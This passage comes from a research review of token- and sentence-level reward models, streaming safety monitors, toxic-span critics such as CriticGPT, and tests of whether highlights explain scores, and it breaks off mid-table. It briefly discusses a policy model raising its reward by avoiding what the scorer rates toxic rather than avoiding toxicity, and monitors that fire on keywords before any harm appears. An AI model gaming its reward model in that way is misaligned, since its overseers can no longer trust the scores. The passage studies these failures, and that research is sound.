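Repeated insults cause a different error. If one insult raises the score from 0 to 0.85 and an equally rude one raises it to 0.90, the second is penalized only 0.05. If a friendly third sentence then dilutes the text and lowers the score to 0.70, that sentence receives a reward of +0.20, although both insults are still there.

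### Why less toxic output doesn't prove accurate location

Wu and colleagues used this reward to train GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, on prompts known to provoke toxic continuations. They sampled four continuations per prompt, took the worst toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores. Lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
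| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Trained with one reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Trained with a reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence rewards clearly worked better. Wu and colleagues offer as one explanation that these rewards locate the toxic content, but there is another. When we add up the sentence rewards for a text, the intermediate scores cancel and leave

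toxicity of an empty text − toxicity of the finished text.

The whole-text reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, which differs from the sum of the sentence rewards only by a constant. Both versions therefore rank finished texts identically, but the sentence version gives some of the reward earlier. Earlier feedback can speed up learning even when it penalizes the wrong sentence. For example, a policy model that learned not to mention tenants after rats would have solved the problem just as well as one that learned not to mention rats.

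The set-up also limits what we can conclude about location. The continuations stopped at 48 tokens, which is room for two or three sentences, so the toxicity had few possible locations. Perspective both supplied the reward and scored the results, so a policy model could improve its score by avoiding text that Perspective rates as toxic, whether or not it is. Finally, the penalty for diverging from the starting model had a weight of 0.1 with sentence rewards and 0.3 with the whole-text reward. Wu and colleagues chose these values to make the two models similarly fluent, but they also found that a heavier penalty leaves more toxicity in the output.

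A more direct test would keep the rewards but shuffle them among the sentences of each text. If toxicity fell just as far, the placement of the rewards would have contributed little to the drop.

### Sentence scores learned from preferences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, apply the same subtraction to a reward model that learns from ordinary preferences, without any marked passages. A sentence's score is the model's output after the sentence minus its output before. Simply adding these scores would make the intermediate outputs cancel again, and the result would be an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore give each sentence a learned weight:

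score of the reply = Σ_i w_i × [r(sentences 1 to i) − r(sentences 1 to i − 1)].

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the whole reply. Training fits the weighted total to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies, this model averaged 80.7 percent, compared with 78.0 for an ordinary reward model. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks. On the safety questions, which are closest to value violations, the two scored nearly the same, 77.2 and 77.0 percent.

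Qiu and colleagues also trained a policy model on sentence scores computed as differences between an ordinary reward model's scores. Their own policy model beat that one in 76.5 percent of comparisons, but beat a model that had received the ordinary reward only at the end in 58.5 percent. So the crude sentence scores were worse for training than no sentence scores. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the errors that reward models trained on complete replies make on incomplete ones, which fits Nikulkov's results on the first halves of replies.

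The only evidence that the new scores fall on the right sentences is one example. A student asks about dropping out of college, and the model scores two practical suggestions in the reply highly and a third, unhelpful sentence low. Those scores are sensible, but nobody had marked the sentences independently.

### What a token label marks

Labelling tokens by hand is slow, so developers have looked for automatic substitutes. Many come from work on streaming monitors, models that check a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it and stop it if it turns harmful. Like reward models, these monitors score outputs against a standard.

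The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* learned from about 29,000 replies. A language model first picked out the harmful sentences, and the grammatical rule described earlier then marked their content words. Other monitors use onset labels, in which every token before a certain point counts as safe and every token after it as harmful. We can compare these rules on the bread reply, taking the nine insulting words as the right answer:

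| Labelling rule | Words labelled harmful | Span F1 over words |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a sentence | "but you are clearly too stupid to read a recipe" | 0.95 |
| Onset | everything from "you are clearly" to the end | 0.72 |
| Whole sentence | "Most people" to "recipe" | 0.67 |
| Content words in the harmful sentence | people, work, week, stupid, read, recipe | 0.40 |

The content-word rule produces the most fine-grained labels, but they match worst. The rule gets its location information from the sentence label, and its grammatical step then removes words such as "you" and "too" that are part of the insult.

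The researchers chose this rule after trying two others. One marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version. The other had GPT-4o-mini make harmful sentences harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked those words. Deletion sounds the most promising for localization because it is meant to pick out the words that cause the harm. In one example from the instructions, "insurance fraud or property theft" becomes "insurance or property". But another example cuts "regardless of" from a harmless sentence about treating people with respect, so some of the bad labels may have come from bad examples.

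The researchers read samples and found neither alternative reliable. They then trained a monitor on each kind of label and compared how well the monitors judged whole replies. The monitor trained on the content-word rule's labels scored highest, with an F1 of 97.9 percent, against 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the probability difference. These scores support using the rule to train a monitor, but they don't show whether "week" was labeled correctly.

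*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, trains a model to turn the rejected reply in a pair into the chosen one, and to leave chosen replies unchanged. Given a new reply, the model produces its own version, and comparing the two gives each token in the reply a score. Tokens score +1 until the two versions diverge. After that, each token scores −1 if the model would have written a different token at that point, and 0 if it would have written the same one.

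A negative label therefore marks a departure from the preferred wording, which is not necessarily a violation. In an illustration by Zhou and colleagues, a reply opens with "Making bombs is unsafe" and continues with "If", a harmless word that gets −1 because the model would have started the next sentence differently. In the bread reply, "Try again" could get −1 just because the model preferred "Have another go".

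These labels still helped in training. In a test of safe dialogue with a 2-billion-parameter model, the policy model trained on the labels had a safety win rate of 88 percent against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 59 percent for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The model trained on the labels also stayed more useful, while the ordinary reward pushed the other towards refusing to answer.

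### Monitors that fire before the harm

Onset labels are at least meant to mark a definite place. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how to find it automatically. For each token, language models write many continuations of the reply up to that point, and the method checks how many are unsafe. This check alone would only predict harm, because a model can continue a harmless opening harmfully, so a second language model must also judge the text so far to be unsafe. The first token that passes both checks becomes the boundary, and all later tokens are also labeled harmful.

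*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses the same pattern, but in the first phase of training it counts an error within 16 tokens of the onset five times as much as an error elsewhere. *Kelp* (2025) uses no token labels. It trains its monitor on verdicts about whole replies and adds a penalty whenever the predicted harm falls from one token to the next.

None of these methods teaches a monitor where a violation ends. That is reasonable for a system built to stop the reply, but it makes the output poor at marking which passage is harmful. In the bread reply, the monitor would mark the advice about fresh flour as harmful because it follows the insult.

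It is doubtful that monitors find even the beginning of a violation. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that its monitor, after seeing an average of only 18 percent of the tokens, judges replies about as well as a model that reads them in full. But the monitor also reads the user's request, so its early judgments may not come from locating the harm. In the paper's dataset, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful replies answered harmful requests, while most of the harmless replies answered harmless ones. Guessing from the requests alone would correctly classify 79 percent of the replies. Refusals are also usually recognizable from their first few words.

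The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Most unsafe replies in existing data turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can look effective by reacting to the request or to early keywords. The report also considers content-word labels unreliable for testing where harm begins. Its own annotations instead record the first sentence at which the text so far becomes unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) also uses sentence labels, covering eight kinds of harm, arguing that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions.

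*NExT-Guard* (2026) compared the point where each monitor stepped in with the first token that annotators had marked as explicitly harmful, using 300 replies. The content-word monitor and Qwen3Guard's both tended to step in before anything harmful had appeared, often near the start of the reply. The researchers attribute this to the monitors overreacting to keywords. The content-word monitor may also have learned to anticipate harm, because its training rewarded token predictions that agreed with the verdict on the finished reply.

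NExT-Guard's own monitor, which needs no token labels, matched the marked positions much more closely. However, the comparison covers only the overall spread of positions, so a monitor could match it while flagging some replies too early and others too late. The researchers also picked replies whose unsafe spans were easy to locate.

### Training a classifier to concentrate on the toxic words

All these models learn to output labels. ToxiTrace, the method of Li and colleagues, instead changes what a toxicity classifier responds to, so that attribution gives better highlights. It starts from a RoBERTa classifier trained on whole Chinese texts. Gradients show which stretches of a text affect the classifier most, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, uses those stretches as hints to mark the toxic spans. Training then continues with an added penalty for every pair of a toxic token i and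 a harmless token j:

penalty = max(0, g_j − g_i + 1),

where g is the size of the gradient at a token. If a slur has a gradient of 1.4 and a place name 0.9, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears only once the slur's gradient exceeds the place name's by at least 1. Another penalty pushes the gradients of harmless tokens down and those of toxic tokens up. The classifier also learns from explanations that a language model wrote for and against calling each text toxic.

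The test used the same 2,533 texts with marked spans that Li and colleagues had used to compare attribution methods. A predicted span counted as correct if it overlapped a marked one by more than half.

| System | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on whole-text labels | 65.1 |
| ToxiTrace without the gradient penalties | 65.2 |
| ToxiTrace without Gemini's spans | 72.0 |
| ToxiTrace | 77.9 |
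| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 |

The improvement disappears without the gradient penalties. Surprisingly, more than half of it remains when the classifier can focus only on its own rough highlights. Gemini's spans mainly raised recall, from 66 to 86 percent, though precision fell from 80 to 71 percent.

The full version comes close to Gemini and marks the whole test set in about two minutes, while Gemini took about an hour and a half. That speed would matter for a reward model that has to score millions of replies. But the evidence covers only Chinese social media, and Li and colleagues say their method doesn't handle insults disguised with similar-sounding characters.

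### What happens on unfamiliar text

A reward model has to judge whatever the policy model writes, and that text differs a great deal from the comments in most marked collections. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect of a smaller change by training span taggers on news comments (SemEval) and testing them on posts from Twitter and Gab (HateXplain), and the reverse. These are the F1 scores on toxic posts, in percent:

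| Method | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain / SemEval | SemEval, trained on SemEval / HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on marked spans | 74.9 / 42.7 | 64.4 / 25.7 |
| Integrated gradients on a BERT classifier | 54.0 / 34.2 | 57.6 / 35.0 |
| Word list built from marked spans | 64.7 / 24.6 | 59.8 / 13.6 |
| Best ready-made word list | 47.4 | 46.1 |

BERT is easily the best on familiar text, but on unfamiliar text it scores lower than a ready-made list of abusive words, which doesn't depend on either collection. BERT's 25.7 is only six points above the 19.7 that a system would score on the SemEval test set by never marking anything. When a classifier first had to decide which posts were toxic, BERT's score fell to 20.3, almost the same as marking nothing.

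Part of the drop comes from the annotations. Schouten and colleagues reread 450 of the errors and found doubtful labels in 41 percent of those on HateXplain and 24 percent of those on SemEval. But many were real errors. BERT, when trained on HateXplain and tested on news comments, missed openly toxic words in 32 percent of the errors examined, compared with 2 percent for the word list. It also sometimes marked the target of abuse as part of the abuse, such as "republican" in a post telling Republicans they weren't welcome.

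BERT is a small model from 2018, and a current one would probably transfer better. Model-written text also isn't necessarily harder. Atil and colleagues found that language models were about 20 percent more accurate on the GPT-3 texts than on the human-written texts in their collection. But the GPT-3 texts are short, so there is little to search through, and most of the models tested were much better at finding a toxic span when it was the entire sentence than when it was part of one.

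When Wu and colleagues compared their policy model with ChatGPT, they evaluated ChatGPT's answers by hand because reward models trained on the output of T5-large might not work on them. The same problem could arise within a single training run, because the policy model's writing changes as it learns while the reward model stays fixed.

Marks on chatbots' own replies would narrow the gap. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in long replies and gave a reason for each. The researchers used these marks mainly to have the chatbot revise its replies, but a reward model would need the same kind of data, disliked passages with reasons, to learn which passages people object to and why.

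## Can critic models quote the passage that is wrong?

Critic models can usually copy words from a text exactly, but they are less reliable at choosing which words to quote. In a 2025 test on toxic texts, the best large language model had a span F1 of 0.65, lower than that of a much smaller model trained on marked spans. Critics have a better record on code, where an early one caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, although it also reported bugs that weren't there.

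### From an objection to a position

A span tagger such as BERT outputs a label for every token it reads. A critic model only writes new text, so a program has to work out which words of the original the critic means. The usual solution is to have the critic quote them. For the rude bread reply, the critic might write "insults the user" and copy out "you are clearly too stupid to read a recipe". The program searches the reply for that string and finds it at words 27 to 35.

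*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) calls quoting the passage "matching" and compares it with two other methods. In tagging, the model copies out the whole text and puts markers around the relevant part. In indexing, the model gives the positions of the first and last characters of that part.

Models tend to correct typos and capitalization when they copy text, so their quotes may match nothing in the original. They are also bad at counting characters, which makes the character positions they give unreliable. A short quote can also match in several places. If a reply says "that was a stupid oven to buy" and later "you are stupid", the quote "stupid" matches both, but only the second insults the user.

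Semin and colleagues deal with the copying problem by restricting what the model can write. When it opens a quotation, it can only choose a token that occurs in the text. After that, it can only continue with whatever comes next in the text or close the quotation. This guarantees that every quote appears in the text, but the model can still start in the wrong place and quote the wrong passage. If a phrase is repeated, the model must also say which occurrence it means, which again requires counting.

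The four tasks used to test these approaches included finding grammatical errors and mistranslations, but none involved toxicity. Tagging was the most robust, while matching was competitive and needed less output.

### Language models on TRuST

Atil and colleagues used tagging to test language models on TRuST, the collection in which three students marked the toxic spans. They prompted each model to put toxic words in double square brackets and change nothing else, or to answer "all sentence" if the text was toxic but no particular words were.

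| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on marked spans | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
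| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o found most of the words that the students marked, but nearly half of what it marked was wrong by their standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more selective and missed more than half of the marked words. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the larger Llama model a lot and Sonnet slightly, but made GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model worse. The o4-mini model, which reasons before it answers, scored well below GPT-4o.

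Atil and colleagues conclude that language models are weak at social reasoning. That may be true, but SpanBERT also had the advantage of training on the same students' marks, from which it could learn how much text they tended to mark. The other models had to infer this from the prompt. Both Llama models improved with one worked example in the prompt, and Sonnet improved with two, which suggests that some of their errors came from missing information about the students' marking habits. Even with up to six examples, though, no prompted model outperformed SpanBERT.

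The test used about 465 texts, all toxic, so it didn't measure how often these models would mark something in a harmless text. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 whether Chinese posts were toxic, and both were right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a small RoBERTa classifier trained for the task. They argue that large models are good at extracting toxic spans from a text already known to be toxic, but worse at deciding whether a text is toxic. This gives some reason for concern, because a critic has to do both.

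Newer models have since replaced all of these. The most recent large model for which we found a toxic-span score is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80.4 percent on the Chinese texts. We found no scores for the leading models of 2026. They may well do better, but we can only guess by how much.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

The best-documented critic is still CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 from a GPT-4-family model. It belongs to an earlier generation, but its evaluation remains a useful example of how to test critics.

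McAleese and colleagues took Python code that ChatGPT had written and paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in it. The contractors explained each bug as if they had just caught it in a colleague's code. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once. They rated several critiques of the code overall and on whether each one mentioned the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, invented a bug or complained about trivia. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

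In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The function only checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and explained the weakness. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

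CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and then to the reviewers' limited knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. On code with natural bugs that earlier raters had noticed, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63 percent of the time.

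The critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but the rate was still quite high. There was also a direct trade-off, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely both to include the real bug and to include a false one. OpenAI controlled this by forcing the critic to start new quotations, generating 28 critiques per answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

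reward model's score + c × number of quoted passages.

A larger c favours critiques with more quotations, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training.

People working with CriticGPT started from its comments, often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were much more complete than the critiques people wrote alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unaided people.

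Critics also sometimes found faults that scoring models missed, even when the two came from similar models. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to output only the probability that a piece of code was correct. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54 percent of the time.

Some evidence comes from outside programming. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique and agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6 percent of the time. This comparison favors the critic because the 24 percent covers only answers it had picked out.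 In about three quarters of those cases, the critique didn't persuade the reviewer that the answer was seriously flawed.

### Why a planted violation is harder to make

When a contractor plants a bug, comparing the altered code with the original shows exactly which characters changed, and the contractor's note explains what is wrong with them. Someone judging a critique then only has to check whether it mentions that bug, without having to find it first. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about its other qualities.

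However, a critique counted as catching the bug if its comments described the bug, whether or not it quoted the lines the contractor had changed. The results therefore show that CriticGPT could describe bugs, but we have to assume that it usually quoted the right lines.

Crude insults are easy to plant in polite replies, but a list of rude words would find most of them. Subtler violations are harder to plant because people may not agree that they are violations. Suppose a mother of two asks a chatbot whether to apply for a management job, and it replies, "You have the experience, so apply." Someone then adds, "but think about how your children would cope with the hours." Some readers would call the addition sexist and others sensible, and who is right may depend on whether the chatbot gives fathers the same advice. A programmer can settle a dispute about a bug by running the code, but there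 is no equivalent test for this dispute.

Researchers could keep only the additions that nearly all fresh readers object to. That would give a reliable answer key, but it would remove the borderline cases, where people most need a critic's help.

Omissions are a more promising case. If someone deletes the warning about bleeding from a good reply to the person on warfarin, we know exactly where the fault is, which we couldn't learn from ordinary annotation. But a critic can't quote text that isn't there, so the scoring rule would have to accept a quotation of the words on either side of the gap.

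Planted faults also differ from natural ones. In the OpenAI study, they were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. After training on them, CriticGPT left out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, until OpenAI made it produce more quotations. A critic trained on planted insults could similarly stop reporting flattery.

### Turning toxic quotations into rewards

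A program can turn a critic's quotation into token-level rewards by matching it to positions in the text. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did this for toxicity. In one setup, GPT-3.5 was the critic for a small policy model, GPT-2 large. In another, Llama 2 was both critic and policy model. The critic's prompt defined toxic language, asked for the shortest possible spans and gave three worked examples.

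One of those examples was a remark that women have no talent for physics and might as well not try it. Its marked spans are "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it", a sensible choice for a sentence with no rude words. In another example, about a cabbie who drives away yelling "I'm going to kill you!", the marks cover "kill you!" and, oddly, "yelling", which only describes how the cabbie spoke.

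The reward for token t combines the usual score for the whole text with the critic's marks:

r_t = a × (score for the whole text, given only at the last token) + b × (critic's mark on token t).

In the toxicity experiments, the first score was 1 minus Perspective's toxicity rating, so a rating of 0.7 for the bread reply would give a score of 0.3. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5, each word is one token, and every quoted token gets a mark of −1, the value the researchers used for negative passages in film reviews. A critic that quotes the nine-word insult then subtracts 4.5 points in total, while one that quotes only "stupid" subtracts 0.5. The first critic penalizes the same fault nine times as heavily because it quotes more words.

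The critic's marks clearly improved training. Cao and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged the worst toxicity rating:

| Policy model | Before training | Whole-text reward only | With the critic's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, worst toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| GPT-2 large, prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | 52.0 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 as its own critic, worst toxicity | – | 0.276 | 0.176 |

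The critic's marks again did better than Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards under the same conditions, with a worst toxicity of 0.050 compared with 0.081.

Cao and colleagues never compared the critic's spans with human marks, but they did test whether the placement mattered. When they rewarded the same proportion of tokens at random, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the benefit comes from the critic assigning credit accurately. This is better evidence than a low toxicity rating alone, but the random rewards fell on harmless texts as often as on toxic ones, as well as on the wrong words. A policy model could have learned a lot just from which texts the critic marked. Shuffling the marks within each text, the test suggested earlier for sentence rewards, would have avoided this problem.

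### Text2Grad and exact quotation

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to write critiques. GPT-4o reasoned about each of thousands of outputs, wrote a paragraph of criticism and listed short "good" and "poor" spans that the criticism supported. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the same kind of critique and lists. To turn the lists into rewards, a program finds the first and last character of each span and gives every token inside it +1 if the span is "good" or −1 if it is "poor". All other tokens get 0.

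The outputs were summaries of Reddit posts, answers to general questions and Python code, so the faults were mostly errors of fact, relevance or logic. The researchers removed the few GPT-4o spans that were not exact quotations. They also measured how well the trained reward model reproduced GPT-4o's negative marks, and asked people to judge 100 of its critiques from each dataset.

| Outputs | GPT-4o's spans that were exact quotations (%) | Reward model's negative tokens, precision / recall | Critiques and spans that people accepted (%) |
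|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 99.1 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 94 |
| Summaries | 98.7 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 86 |
| Answers to questions | 97.5 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 82 |

The first column shows that the quoted words appear in the reply, which rules out invented and reworded quotations. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the rewards have a firm basis in the text, but it doesn't show that the quoted words are the faulty ones, let alone that they are the critic's real reason for objecting. A critic that wrongly objected to "25 degrees" in the bread reply would also be quoting exactly.

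The second column is less encouraging. On answers to questions, more than half of the tokens the reward model penalized were ones GPT-4o hadn't penalized, and the reward model missed 78 percent of those GPT-4o had. It exactly reproduced 167 of GPT-4o's 812 poor spans in that dataset. The precision of 0.46 is a problem by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who argue that precision matters more than recall because a missed token only gets no reward, while a wrongly penalized one pushes training in the wrong direction.

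People accepted 82 percent of the critiques despite the poor match with GPT-4o, possibly because an answer can contain several weak phrases. GPT-4o was told to list only the most important ones, so a reward model that chose a different but reasonable phrase would not match the list, even though a person would accept it. The human check was also easier to pass. The judges saw a highlighted phrase next to an argument for highlighting it, and didn't have to mark the text themselves first, so they could easily have accepted a plausible highlight and overlooked a worse fault elsewhere.

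Wang and colleagues also give an example of an omission. GPT-4o correctly criticized a summary for leaving out a writer's worry that the manuscript might be rejected. A reader could act on that criticism, but the poor spans GPT-4o listed were "first time author" and "finding a good editor", and neither phrase is wrong. The instructions for summaries allowed it to list phrases that more important content could replace, so the token rewards derived from the criticism penalized harmless words for the missing worry.

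The rewards still helped in training. On four programming tests, the policy model trained with them solved an average of 66.1 percent of problems, compared with 62.5 percent for a model trained with ordinary whole-output rewards. The benefit depended on how the critic chose its spans. When GPT-4o listed spans without reasoning first, the average fell to 59.2 percent, lower than the 61.1 percent before any training.

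### When several models name the same token

One way to reduce a single critic's mistakes is to ask several critics and have people check the cases where they agree. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find the first wrong token in outputs where small language models had failed a task. For each failed output, GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each named one token and briefly explained the choice. The tokens were numbered so that the models didn't have to count them. People then reviewed the cases where at least two models agreed.

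| Task | At least two models name the same token (%) | At least two within 3 tokens (%) | People accept the choice, same token / within 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 74.3 | 89.2 | 96.4 / 90.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.0 | 88.0 | 78.6 / 86.4 |
| Code | 57.4 | 86.7 | 80.0 / 97.3 |

Random choices would have agreed in 8 percent of cases or fewer, so the models were clearly responding to something in the text. However, requiring only two of the four models to agree is a lenient test. Four models form six pairs, and a match in any one pair is enough, so any two particular models must agree less often than the table suggests. As in the Text2Grad study, people's acceptance is weaker evidence because they were checking a proposal instead of searching the text themselves.

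Some failures also have no clear starting point. Tan and colleagues dropped 43 percent of the failed programs because they couldn't identify a first wrong token, compared with 7 percent of the mathematical solutions and none of the outputs that broke an instruction.

The method would be a cheap way to collect marked passages in chatbots' replies, which are still scarce, but so far it has been applied only to tasks where an output clearly fails. With values, models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake. For example, they could all miss the remark about the applicant's children, and then nobody would review it. The tolerance of three tokens would also need adjusting. In the bread reply, one model might mark the start of the insult at "you" and another at "stupid". These words are four tokens apart, so the rule would count the models as disagreeing even though they marked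 the same insult.

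## Is the highlighted passage the real reason for the score?

The highlighted passage often isn't the real reason for the score, even when the highlight looks right. In a 2026 test on three reward models trained on preferences, GPT-4o suggested reasons for the models' scores. Only 35 to 38 percent of those reasons held up when researchers added the supposed cause to one reply and removed it from another. Researchers can also make a classifier's highlights match people's marks more closely without changing the classifier.

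### Taking the words out, or leaving nothing else

Deletion tests of faithfulness come in two forms. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's confidence falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, a study of hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English, define them as

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

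sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone),

where x is the text, r the highlighted words and P the probability that the classifier gives its label. A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier gives "You are clearly too stupid to read a recipe" a 0.90 probability of being toxic. Here are three possible highlights, with invented scores:

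| Highlight | P without it | P of it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| too stupid to read a recipe | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| read a recipe | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

"Read a recipe" clearly didn't produce the score. The six-word highlight scores better than "stupid" on both measures, partly because it is longer. Highlighting the whole sentence would give a sufficiency of zero, so these measures can only compare highlights of similar length. Rehman and colleagues keep the length fixed by always using the five highest-ranked words.

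The sign changes for a reward model because removing a fault should raise the score. Sufficiency is also harder to interpret, since a reward model could give the nine insulting words from the bread reply a low score just for not answering a question about sourdough.

### Broken sentences

Without "stupid", the sentence reads "You are clearly too to read a recipe". Classifiers see few sentences like that in training, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 comes from losing the insult and how much from the broken grammar. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to SHAP and similar methods in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input rather than what the word did in the original. Large language models may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because even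 changes in spacing or punctuation can alter their answers, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared deleting words with masking them and found similar sufficiency scores on four small language models. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods leave broken text. A better control would remove the same number of harmless words from the same sentence. If the probability also fell by 0.5, the fall after removing "stupid" would be weak evidence that the word itself mattered.

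Madsen and colleagues build an answer to the objection into their definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the text, and set two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each change to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

Validity requires that the model's training prepared it for the changed texts.

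In the earlier example of "You stupid idiot", neither word deletion nor Shapley values give an attribution that is faithful both when one word is removed and when two are, unless the tolerance is very generous. Word deletion gave "stupid" a share of 0.1 and "idiot" a share of 0.2, which are exactly right if only one of them is removed. But removing both lowers the score by 0.9, and the shares add up to only 0.3. The Shapley values, 0.35 and 0.50, add up to 0.85, which is close to 0.9, but they greatly overstate the effect of removing either word alone.

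To make the test valid, Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to restore randomly masked tokens in text, so a masked word is familiar input. A developer could train a reward model similarly by masking random words in the replies that people compared, although their preferences may no longer apply if a mask hides an insult. A model that predicts masked words well could also infer the missing insult from "you are clearly too ___ to read a recipe" and keep the score low. The test would then be valid, but it would measure only what the word adds to its context.

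### Rewriting instead of deleting

Another way around the objection is to replace the highlighted passage with natural text, such as "but you are nearly there" instead of the insult. The rewrite may change something else too. To account for this, *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, has a language model rewrite the text and then rewrite it back.

Suppose the rude bread reply scores −1.8 and the version rewritten without the insult scores +2.6, partly because the language model also tidied the prose. When the language model puts an insult back into the rewrite, the score falls to −1.3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the insult lowers the score by 4.4 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are equally tidy, reduces that estimate to 3.9. This correction works only if both rewrites introduce much the same side effects.

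He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used rewrites to test explanations of real reward models. An explainer saw two replies to the same prompt and listed specific behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score. In the case of two baking replies, a reason might be that one of them names a temperature. The researchers then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. These are the shares of reasons that passed both tests:

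| Reward model | Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Best explainer trained on test results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, random changes would pass both tests about 25 percent of the time, so GPT-4o did only modestly better than chance. Training the explainer on which reasons had passed improved its results, but more than half of its reasons still failed. Clumsy rewrites may have made some correct reasons fail. The reasons also described general behaviours rather than specific passages, though the same procedure would work for a highlighted passage.

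### Matching people and moving the score

In the hate speech classifiers mentioned at the start, highlights that overlapped more with people's marks didn't always go with a larger fall in confidence. Muscato and colleagues trained these BERT classifiers on human marks in two ways. MRP hides some of the marks, trains the classifier to predict them, and then trains it on the labels alone. SRA trains on labels and marks together, with a penalty when the classifier's attention moves away from the marked words. In both cases, the highlights come from the classifier's attention.

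Overlap is measured with IoU-F1, which counts a highlight as a match only if the words it shares with the human marks make up at least about half of the words in the two combined. Several versions were trained on the share of annotators who marked each word, and the "soft" rows show the one with the best overlap.

| Collection | Training | Overlap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
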